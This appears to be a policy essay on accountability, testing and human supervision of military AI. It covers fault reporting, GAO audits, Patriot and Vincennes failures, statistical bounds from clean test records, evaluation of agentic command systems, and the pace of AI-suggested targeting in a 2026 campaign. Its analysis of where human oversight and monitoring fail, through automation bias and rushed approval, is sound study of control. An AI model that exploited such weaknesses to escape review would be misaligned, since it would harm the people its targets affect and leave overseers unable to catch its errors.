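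Somebody then has to work out what kind of fault it is. An integrator or an engineer working beside the unit can do this faster than a distant office, as Kessel Run's liaison officers did during the Kabul airlift. The developers need new images if the training data lacked tractors in snow, but new images won't help if the operator misunderstood the display. Whoever reported the fault should also be told the answer, because soldiers who never hear what happened will probably stop reporting.

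However, operators' complaints are a biased record of the detector's errors. Over the town in the earlier example, the detector raised 495 false alarms and missed 10 military vehicles. Operators notice the false alarms, but they have no reason to look at vehicles that the detector did not flag. Developers who relied on complaints would make the detector flag fewer vehicles, and it would then miss more military ones.

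To measure the misses, somebody has to check a random sample of the ignored vehicles. The detector ignored 9,415 vehicles over the town, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one missed military vehicle, too few to learn much from. At the front it ignored 7,800 vehicles, 200 of them military, so a sample of the same size would contain about 26. Developers therefore need reports from the front to learn about misses, as well as reports from the town, which is a good place to learn about false alarms.

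In its strategy memo, the Pentagon promises faster feedback, "within days not years". But it also says that future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and its effect on the mission. Usage is a poor sign of quality, since it also rises when commanders order people to use a tool or operators stop questioning it. The memo does not require units to report errors.

### What agencies learned and failed to pass on

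A fault report that nobody keeps helps only one office. GAO, the congressional watchdog that had investigated the Dhahran failure, examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies and 44 related contracts and agreements for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Only four of the purchases were the Pentagon's: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, a targeting aid for a new infantry combat vehicle, and Project Linchpin, an Army programme for AI infrastructure and testing. GAO chose the sample for variety, so it does not show how common any problem is.

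The clearest lapse was at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which used AI to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Its officials told the vendor that the model struggled to distinguish between types of dwellings. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They wrote none of this down, and FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months, though it has since retired the system. Staff using the same contract elsewhere might never have learned of either problem. An army unit that inherits a detector from a unit in another region could likewise be unaware of its known problems.

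The Department of Veterans Affairs made a similar mistake. In January 2023 it gave up on software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, because the improvement did not justify the extra cost. Officials kept no record of what they had learned, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

Officials at all four agencies explained to GAO that their departments' policies did not require them to record such lessons. The White House budget office had told agencies in April 2025 to share what they knew through a common online repository, but they had little to put in it. All four agreed to change their policies. A requirement will produce records, but not necessarily frank ones, because an official who has just renewed a contract has little reason to record the product's shortcomings.

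The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries that iterative development needs, and they wrote performance measures into later contracts. They also worked in 90-day cycles and gave several vendors small contracts to try out their products before buying more. Their experience qualifies the case against fixed requirements. Programmers should be free to revise a design, but a buyer needs to specify some requirements before it can insist on fixes.

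Contracts can also prevent repairs. To meet a deadline, FEMA bought a planning tool through an existing contract, so it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. It had also failed to obtain certain data rights for the damage-assessment tool, so it could not share the results with other federal and state agencies. A military buyer would make an equivalent mistake if its contract gave engineers no right to see field logs or ended their duties at delivery. The buyer should settle beforehand who may see the logs, how quickly the vendor must respond to a fault and whether another company may take over the work.

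The Pentagon's memo tells programme managers to demand interfaces and documentation good enough for another company to connect its own components without the main contractor's help. This should make a bad component easier to replace, but the new company may not know why the old component failed. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. If so, forces should pay for continuing support as well as for software.

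### The Army's own developers

Soldiers who program may be the people best placed to connect programmers with other soldiers. But Perkins (2020), in *Trust Algorithms?*, complained that the US Army denied its uniformed AI engineers data, software and computing power. Requests for data could take weeks as one office after another declined to decide. One data owner mailed an engineer a laptop with the programs already installed, because it did not trust the engineer to download the information. Engineers who could not install standard software libraries had to rebuild common algorithms from scratch.

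Perkins, an Army reservist who also worked in national security cloud computing, had a stake in looser rules and dismissed most security objections quickly. But Perkins also pointed out that the Pentagon was giving contractors such as Palantir wide access to sensitive data while refusing it to its own people, and that comparison is hard to answer.

Much of this has since changed. Perkins had asked the services to recognise AI engineers formally, and on October 31, 2025, the Army created a career field for AI officers, called 49B. Officers could apply to transfer into it from January 5, 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2025). Under the January 2026 memo, anyone who refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days, which helps that office more than it helps individual officers working with AI in the field.

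The Army Data Operations Center, which opened in April 2026, deals more directly with the captain's problem. Units anywhere in the world can ask it for help with data they cannot reach. *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year* (Harper, 2026) quotes its director, Colonel Reginald Evans, as saying in November that the center's work had shown from the first day that "we also have a data access problem". Some problems that once took about two months to solve now take days. But the center still relies on borrowed staff, and the Army has extended the trial to October 2027 before deciding whether to make it permanent.

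Access to software has changed in a way Perkins did not foresee. In March 2026 the Pentagon released Agent Designer, which lets any of its 3 million staff build AI assistants without writing code and share them with colleagues for immediate use (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Army's staff college has taught 130 students, nearly two thirds of whom had little or no experience of using AI in operations, to build such assistants (U.S. Army, *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*). It is less clear whether professional engineers in uniform can now get the tools they need. The Army launched Project Gatekeeper in October 2026 to approve software faster, but the project is for outside vendors (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

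A soldier who builds an assistant for their own work is both its developer and its end user, so no information is lost between the two. Problems start when colleagues adopt it. They may trust it because they know its maker, even though the maker may never have tried it on anyone else's work. Officers also change posts every few years, so an assistant can easily remain in use after the only person who knows how it works has left.

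### Who answers for a failure

After system failures serious enough for an inquiry, the armed forces have mostly looked at the people using the system. In *Machine Failing*, Ding found that the Department of Defense's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain, Will Rogers, more than 70 times and never to RCA, which developed Aegis. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but the organisations and officials responsible for the software faced no such consequences. Ding argues that this happens because military operators usually staff inquiry boards and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

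The count of names is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rogers gave the order to fire and any account of the shootdown would mention him often. The inquiry also criticised the equipment and recommended changes to it, but left out how the Navy and RCA came to choose it. Similarly, in the McCain case, a Navy review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on trained operators. The Navy ordered physical throttles but held no one to account for the original design.

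Clark and McLemore (2019), both serving naval aviators at the time, argue in *The Devil You Know* that trained military operators, not vendors, should answer for what a system can safely do. A vendor does not choose where and when to use a weapon, and an autonomous aircraft that is safe in open sky may be dangerous in crowded airspace. Their model is the American minefield in South Korea, which troops mark and monitor closely. If a mine hurts the wrong person, everyone knows which officers were in charge. Clear responsibility also stops a commander from blaming the machine.

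After an accident, Clark and McLemore would ask whether the AI was appropriate for the task, whether people used it correctly in suitable circumstances, and whether it did something unexpected. The first two are questions for operators and commanders. The third may uncover a design flaw that testing missed, and the crew can hardly be held responsible for that.

Clark and McLemore also assume exhaustive testing and operators who know the system's limits. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not know them. Testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the crews' training did not cover this. By Clark and McLemore's own reasoning, much of the responsibility should then move to whoever failed to pass on the warning. They also want operators to help set a system's limits in advance, which is fair only if operators can refuse a bad system. The soldiers who received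 the early Patriot control panel had to use it.

The best reason to extend inquiries to developers and buyers is that their decisions outlast any crew. Dismissing a captain doesn't change the screens on the other ships of the class. Developers can often reply that they built what the customer ordered, as Jaffe's supervisor at RCA did when he pointed out that the Navy had never asked for an altitude-trend indicator. An inquiry therefore has to include the buyer, or each side will blame the other. It also has to examine decisions made long before the failure, since that argument took place more than a decade before the shootdown. If dozens of people each made a small contribution, nobody may end up answering for the result, which Clark and McLemore want to prevent.

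Much of this conflict disappears if one inquiry looks for causes and another decides on punishment. The search for causes should go as far back as the evidence allows. Punishment should depend on what each person knew and could have changed, and a commander will often still be responsible by that standard. After the McCain collision, the National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, identified the touch-screen design as a cause. An outside body has less reason to protect procurement officials, though it may struggle to get secret records from a combat system.

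Separating the search for causes from punishment would also help with everyday reporting. Operators who expect an error report to end their careers have good reason not to file one, and developers then lose their main source of information about faults. Engineers might also stop putting their doubts in writing if lawyers could later use them. Jaffe told Ding that he "wound up literally screaming" at his boss over the indicator. Investigators who went to RCA in 1988 to find causes, with no power to punish, might have heard about that argument while both sides still remembered it.

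## Testing before fielding and after each change

Testing can reveal some faults before they cause a failure, whereas an inquiry can only explain a failure afterward. Testing also gives end users grounds for believing or doubting the developer's claims. But a test covers one version of the software, used by particular people in particular conditions, so someone still has to show that the result applies to the system a soldier is about to use.

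### From a developer's claim to a user's trust

Marijan (2025) proposes in *Trust by Design*, a Canadian policy brief, that armed forces can make trust testable by defining it as "assured reliance, clear claims, evidence and accountability". A developer would then have to state what the system can do, somebody would have to check that claim, and a named person would answer for the result. The brief is mostly about trust between states, so it contains little about how to run the tests.

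In engineering, an assurance case needs claims, evidence and an argument that connects them, according to Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. In the invented example of the vehicle detector, the company that sold it had no sound argument that its desert scores predicted performance in snow.

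A better claim for the detector would state the conditions under which it applies: "In daylight, without snow, from a drone at 1,000 to 2,000 metres, trained operators will wrongly confirm fewer than 1 percent of the civilian vehicles that the detector flags." This claim covers the operators as well as the software, and it gives a number that a test could disprove.

Testers would first run the software alone on thousands of images that its developers had never seen, which is cheap and shows where the detector is weak. They would then have operators use the real screens, with a normal workload and a mixture of correct and false alarms. If the operators and software together performed as claimed, the army would field the detector only within the tested limits, ideally with software that switched it off when the drone flew too high.

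Once the detector was in use, somebody would compare a sample of its results with the test figures. A new software version, region, type of camouflage or group of operators would require at least some retesting. The operators also need to see the detector's limits, such as those in snow, because a certificate marked "passed" would not list them.

### Testing people and software together

Most tests of military AI focus on the algorithm. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, want testers to treat the user as part of the system. Their paper summarises a session at a Seoul summit on responsible military AI and reports no experiment of its own. Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, observes that many designs assume a person will correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally don't check this assumption effectively.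 Testers also often ignore the possibility that a person might overrule the machine when it is right.

Helmer and colleagues point out that a system with a 95 percent reliable algorithm may do worse in practice than one with a 90 percent reliable algorithm, if users struggle to correct the first. They give no figures for the users, so this example applies the earlier formula for team accuracy to hypothetical ones. If operators of the first system reject 5 percent of its correct advice and accept 90 percent of its wrong advice, the team is right about 91 percent of the time. If operators of the second reject 2 percent of its correct advice and accept 30 percent of its wrong advice, the team is right about 95 percent of the time, yet a buyer who compared only the algorithms would choose the first system.

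It is difficult to find enough people for user tests. Testers can run an algorithm on a million images overnight, but Helmer and colleagues say user tests might at best get tens of participants for most systems. Simulated users would help, but nobody has yet validated a way of simulating them. User tests also still tend to come late in development.

Even a good test with users can go out of date, because people change as they get used to a system. Razin and Alexander therefore want tests to last long enough for trust to build. They also recommend combining surveys of users' trust with measures of their behaviour, because surveys capture only what respondents are aware of. Plummer's proposed assessment of operators' trust would need both, along with a record of when the system was right.

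### What a clean test record proves

A system that passes every trial may still fail in use, and a short calculation shows how often. Suppose it fails in a share p of cases. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

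Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 percent, because a system that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300.

The table also shows how long the trials would take a team that could stage ten a day with operators.

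| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they support | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below 10% | 3 days |
| 300 | Below 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 10 months |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% | 8 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials with one failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.6 percent. Developers also cannot repeat the test until they get a clean record and report only that one. A system that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but a 64 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts.

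The trials must also be independent. Three hundred frames of the same parked lorry amount to little more than one trial. If the 300 images show only ten vehicles, and the detector tends to get all the images of a given vehicle right or all of them wrong, the bound is closer to 26 percent than to 1 percent. The same applies when ten operators each make 30 decisions, because someone who misunderstands the display will probably keep making the same mistake.

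Tests can be far smaller in scale than a war, as the Patriot's record shows. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Razin and Alexander, the Army tried the system against aircraft in a few intercept tests, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties. If they flew 20,000, the two aircraft that Patriots shot down amount to one per 10,000 sorties. A system with that failure rate would have a 97 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. The comparison is rough, since many of those aircraft never flew near a Patriot.

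Many of the real flights also had features that none of the test flights had, so even a perfect test record would have been little evidence of how the system would handle them. Discovering that the Patriot could confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles was more useful than hundreds of clean trials, because it gave the Army something to fix. Testers should therefore spend some of their time trying to make a system fail. They cannot use those trials to estimate how often it will fail in ordinary use, because they chose them for being hard.

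### Why updates and open-ended tasks weaken the evidence

Strictly, the count of trials without a failure goes back to zero whenever the software changes. Engineers can sometimes argue that older results still apply, for instance because a new map colour cannot affect the code that identifies targets. They can rarely argue this after retraining a neural network, because retraining may change its behaviour on unrelated images.

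Testers can rerun the old images on the new version within hours, but they also need some new images, or developers will tune the software to the test. Repeating the trials with operators takes much longer, but it matters because operators who have learned where the old version fails may look for errors in the wrong places. In the table's example, a team that needed a month for 300 trials could not finish testing one version before the next replaced it if the system changed every three weeks.

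Test results can also become outdated when the system itself has not been updated. Michael Boardman of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, one of the speakers in Seoul, said that systems must be retested when their setting or use changes, possibly quickly and in the war zone. That requires testers, or at least test equipment, close to the fighting units.

Open-ended tasks are harder to test than tasks such as detecting vehicles in images, where testers can mark each answer right or wrong. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Nobody can list all the situations the agents might face, and experts may disagree about whether an option was good. The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

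Richard and colleagues doubt that existing methods can support a promise that broad. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that a system behaves repeatably and that evidence about it stays current. Agents weaken all eight. An agent chooses its own sources and tools, so testers don't know in advance what information it will use. If it keeps a memory, its behavior may change from one week to the next even though nobody has updated it. Several agents may each produce a sensible plan, but the plans may assign the same fuel trucks to different units.

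Small errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 82 percent of the time. Some agents notice and correct their own errors, so the real figure could be higher, but testing single steps won't show whether an agent does this.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims. An army might be able to show that, when a planning agent plans road convoys for up to ten units from three named databases, the agent uses only roads marked as open and cannot issue an order. It could not show the broader claim that the agent "gives commanders sound options". Testers would inspect the agent's steps as well as its answer, because the agent may have reached a correct plan by luck from an old file. They would also make the same request many times and record how often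 the plan changed. The approval would have an expiry condition and a named owner who would have to renew it.

Some of the methods this approach needs are immature, and Richard and colleagues did not test an agent themselves or assess how well people can supervise one. A commander may also find a convoy planner with so many restrictions less useful than the general assistant the vendor advertised, but the commander can use the restrictions to judge when to rely on the planner.

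### Who does the checking in the United States

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges whether weapons work. It oversees operational testing, in which a system's intended users try it under realistic conditions. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026), and he estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

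The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Over the same period, the list of programmes it oversees shrank from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years at around 240 to 265. The cuts do not explain all of that fall, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended.

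The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more work, often in fields they did not know well, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO identified a risk, not a case where an undetected fault had reached troops. The officers also had an interest in defending their office. Still, undocumented faults are hard for an auditor to find.

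The office also closed a directorate whose duties included emerging technologies, though it added staff for cyber and space. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track buying route outside its formal mandate. Its staff fear that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires. The office lost senior civilians whose rank had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, according to GAO findings quoted in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). That standing matters because a tester who finds a fault has to persuade those leaders to deal with it.

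A separate part of the Pentagon handles "Responsible AI", its term for making AI safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon's AI office sets the policy, and the services and agencies carry it out. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI when GAO audited this work in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, but the real number is probably higher.

The AI office's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council where services and agencies discuss shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four of the services and agencies said they had problems during the gap that other members could have helped with. The council still has no charter, and GAO warned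 that it "is at risk of lapsing again" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026).

GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the main answers:

| Question about the selected AI use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will somebody continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Yes: 7; don't know: 3 |
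| Has the office identified operational risks? | Yes: 6; no: 4 |
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | None do: 4 |

Ten examples are too few to show how common these gaps are among hundreds of uses, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025. But each organisation answered about only one system, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and the Air Force said that too little information was available about the data or algorithms in vendors' proprietary models. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, but GAO set no date for either.

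### The new rules on speed

In the January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the Department of War that "speed wins". He directed its AI office to arrange deliveries from vendors so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also told the office to report monthly on the speed of the department's leading AI projects, but set no equivalent measure for test results.

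The strategy lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, alongside contracting, hiring and restrictions on data. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by law, including the department's own testing rules but not the operational tests that Congress requires. The under secretary for research and engineering set up the board and has also overseen the AI office since August 2025, so the same official is responsible for removing obstacles to AI and for the staff who are supposed to make sure it is safe.

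President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered agencies to revise their buying processes within 120 days so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to adoption.

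The memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each term. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", while robustness includes performance outside the intended conditions. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review, and the defence secretary had 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Trump also called for plans for an AI test range, but only if Congress provides the money.

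### Whether speed and testing conflict

Hegseth argues that delay also endangers soldiers. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, as quoted by Military Times. Barriers in testing and other areas "are now treated as operational risks", he says in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He regards military AI as a race in which American forces would lose their advantage by using models that are months or years old.

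There are good reasons to field software quickly. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late. If a new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, each week of testing means another week of avoidable mistakes. Early use can also reveal problems that testers would never have thought of. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the policy, think the Pentagon was right to remove many of its old barriers.

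Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate the AI models it now adopts so quickly. In May 2026 it went from one supplier of advanced models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. They argue that the usual approach of testing a system once and then using it indefinitely cannot work for models that keep changing. They also expect rushed evaluation to slow adoption in the end, because operators will avoid a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI rested on much the same idea, that trust would overcome hesitation and speed up adoption.

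Some of their criticism of the June memorandum is mistaken. They write that it requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that deadline comes from the January strategy. Their complaint that the memorandum names no office to carry out the assurance work and directs no funding to it is partly fair. Trump said who must write the testing methods, but not who must apply them to each system or who will pay for it.

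Operators might also trust an untested model too much after a few early successes, as some participants did in Tao's nuclear simulation.

The 30-day rule leaves room for a compromise, because Hegseth asked for deliveries that make deployment possible within that time and did not say that every unit must switch. The Pentagon could use a new model for translation and routine drafting within days, after automated tests, and keep the old one in targeting software until operators had tried its replacement. For urgent fixes, it could accept a smaller test and tell users exactly what had not been checked. This would cost more, since the department would have to support two models at once. It would also need testers to decide which uses could safely switch first, and the department has been cutting the number of testers.

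### Britain's rulebook

Britain has relied more on internal rules than on a separate testing office. The defence ministry's AI rulebook, JSP 936, covers a system from planning through use to retirement. It requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and requires riskier projects to get approval from more senior people. It has no equivalent of the American 30-day rule.

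The British arrangement gives responsibility to people who know how their organisation will use the system but also work for the organisation that wants it. The American test office was placed outside the armed services to avoid this conflict. But an official who reviews only major weapons programmes may never see a small software tool that a headquarters uses every day, whereas JSP 936 applies to AI across the ministry.

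JSP 936 is policy, not law, so a British minister could change it without a vote in Parliament. The American office has a legal mandate, but a defence secretary still removed three quarters of its posts. There is also much less public evidence about whether British projects follow their rules. Auditors doing work like GAO's could find out by choosing ten updated systems and asking who retested them, with which users, and whether anyone told the operators what had changed.

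## Supervising a system in operation

Testers cannot try a system in every situation it will meet in war, so armed forces usually have a person supervise it to catch the mistakes that testing missed. Whether the supervisor can catch them depends on how the person and the system share the work, and on what the supervisor knows when they need to intervene.

### In the loop and on the loop

The Patriot allows both forms of supervision. In semi-automatic mode it tracks objects and recommends which to attack, but fires only after an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the operator on the loop.

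John Hawley writes in a report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. The Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft. Its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the decision to engage.

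A supervisor in either position needs time to think, information that does not come from the system itself, and the authority to refuse. They also need the skill to take over and a sound knowledge of the system's limits and what it is doing at that moment. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 shows how missing one of these can defeat the rest. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that a person could take a second look before anything fired. Then a false ballistic missile track appeared. The officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the F/A-18 instead.

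The officer had the authority to refuse and was trying to buy time, but did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight.

Supervision on the loop is also hard to sustain. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a machine that almost always works, and that the less they control it themselves, the slower they are to step in. He considers it unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

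A crew that approves each shot itself will be overwhelmed if an enemy fires a large salvo of ballistic missiles, so putting the operator back in the loop is not always the right solution. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode since before 1992, but he still thinks it has a place in that situation.

### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but the directive does not require a person in the loop. A commander may exercise that judgment by choosing when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023,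 and one official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change", as quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires both approvals again for a weapon modified enough to fall outside its original review. Relevant changes include new algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings and expected enemy countermeasures. This is a sensible way to handle distribution shift, provided that somebody notices the shift and reports it as substantial.

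The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, that show the system's status, and that provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A clear display of the batteries' mode might have saved the F/A-18. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must break it off or request the operator's input.

The directive may soon change. In the June 2026 White House memorandum, President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask what would protect soldiers and allies if a rapid revision shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026).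 Outsiders can hardly tell how much protection the current version gives because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review.

There is also disagreement about which weapons count as autonomous, which Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, proposes to resolve by updating the existing terms. The directive's definition covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Maven falls outside this definition because it proposes targets and leaves the decision to a person. A decision-support system can therefore influence thousands of attacks without the senior review that a single new autonomous munition would need.

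Congress has considered turning parts of the policy into law. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The annual defence bill would require human judgment and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill's drafters did not specify what that judgment would look like. A commander could therefore take it to mean an hour's study of a target or a glance at a screen.

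International texts are more direct about the supervisor's weaknesses. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative of 2023, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand what a system can and cannot do and are less prone to automation bias. Kahn notes that the draft text in the UN talks on autonomous weapons also refers to automation bias. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group in those talks now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", where delegates used to discuss "meaningful human control". The new phrase is closer to the American wording and just as hard to check.

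### The pace of targeting in Iran

The speed of targeting in the American campaign against Iran in 2026 may have left little time for human judgment. The Decoder reported that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten teams reviewing them in parallel, without a break, would have had about 14 minutes per target. The actual number of teams and the length of their reviews are not public.

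By the same arithmetic, a slower review of an hour per target would need 42 teams on duty at all times, or 84 teams working 12-hour shifts.

These figures may make the reviews look more hurried than they were. The military does not attack every suggested target, and Albergotti's sources said that planners choose most fixed targets long in advance and check them again in the last day or two. If the ten teams had two days for the list, they would have 29 minutes per target. But work in a war seldom arrives evenly. If half the targets came up in the first four hours, the teams would have less than five minutes for each of those.

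Fourteen minutes is probably enough time to read a summary and look at a picture, but is unlikely to be enough to order a new picture or find the analyst who wrote the original entry. Before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence to save time.

Errors are also so rare that anyone would find it hard to stay attentive. If one suggestion in 100 is wrong, each of the ten teams will see, on average, one wrong target among the 100 it reviews each day. If the teams catch half of these, five wrong targets still get through every day.

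Software did not force anyone to attack at this rate. A commander could limit the pace to what the reviewers can manage, and ten teams that spend an hour on each target can handle 240 a day. Some mobile targets would then escape, and commanders on the first day of a war may reasonably find that unacceptable. If they attack faster than that, they are choosing to accept more mistakes, and they should not treat the reviewers' approval as evidence that the targets are sound.

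### Whether human approval is a safeguard

Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the U.S. Digital Service, argues in C4ISRNET that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". Dickerson's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. Its makers relied on an operator to confirm each treatment. But the machine stopped so often, and its error messages were so unhelpful, that operators got used to pressing P to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. The software had serious flaws, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal. One operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave the same patient repeated overdoses.

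Dickerson concludes that the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight, because it creates confidence without control. The Therac-25 case only partly supports this. The faulty software would still have given patients overdoses without an operator. The harm from false confidence came afterwards, when hospitals dismissed the possibility of machine error and the manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible.

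Others extend the criticism to supervisors on the loop. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that such oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions", mainly because of automation bias and the short time for decisions. Hawley's experience is consistent with this. American air defences have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody has clearly defined. Hawley writes that, in practice, decision-makers would declare it met by little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

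Politicians of both parties have argued that people should keep making the decisions. Vice President JD Vance told new officers in May not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with people (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the bill's other provisions, said in a statement quoted by NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

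These arguments concern who ought to decide, and they would hold even if people caught no errors. They also give a practical reason to expect people to catch some errors, since someone who will have to answer for a strike has a motive to look closely. But that motive helps little if the reviewer has no time and only the machine's own summary to read.

The congressional hearing of September 16, 2026 gave the defenders limited support. Oliverio reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Approval may still be necessary, but few critics of the current arrangements want to abolish it.

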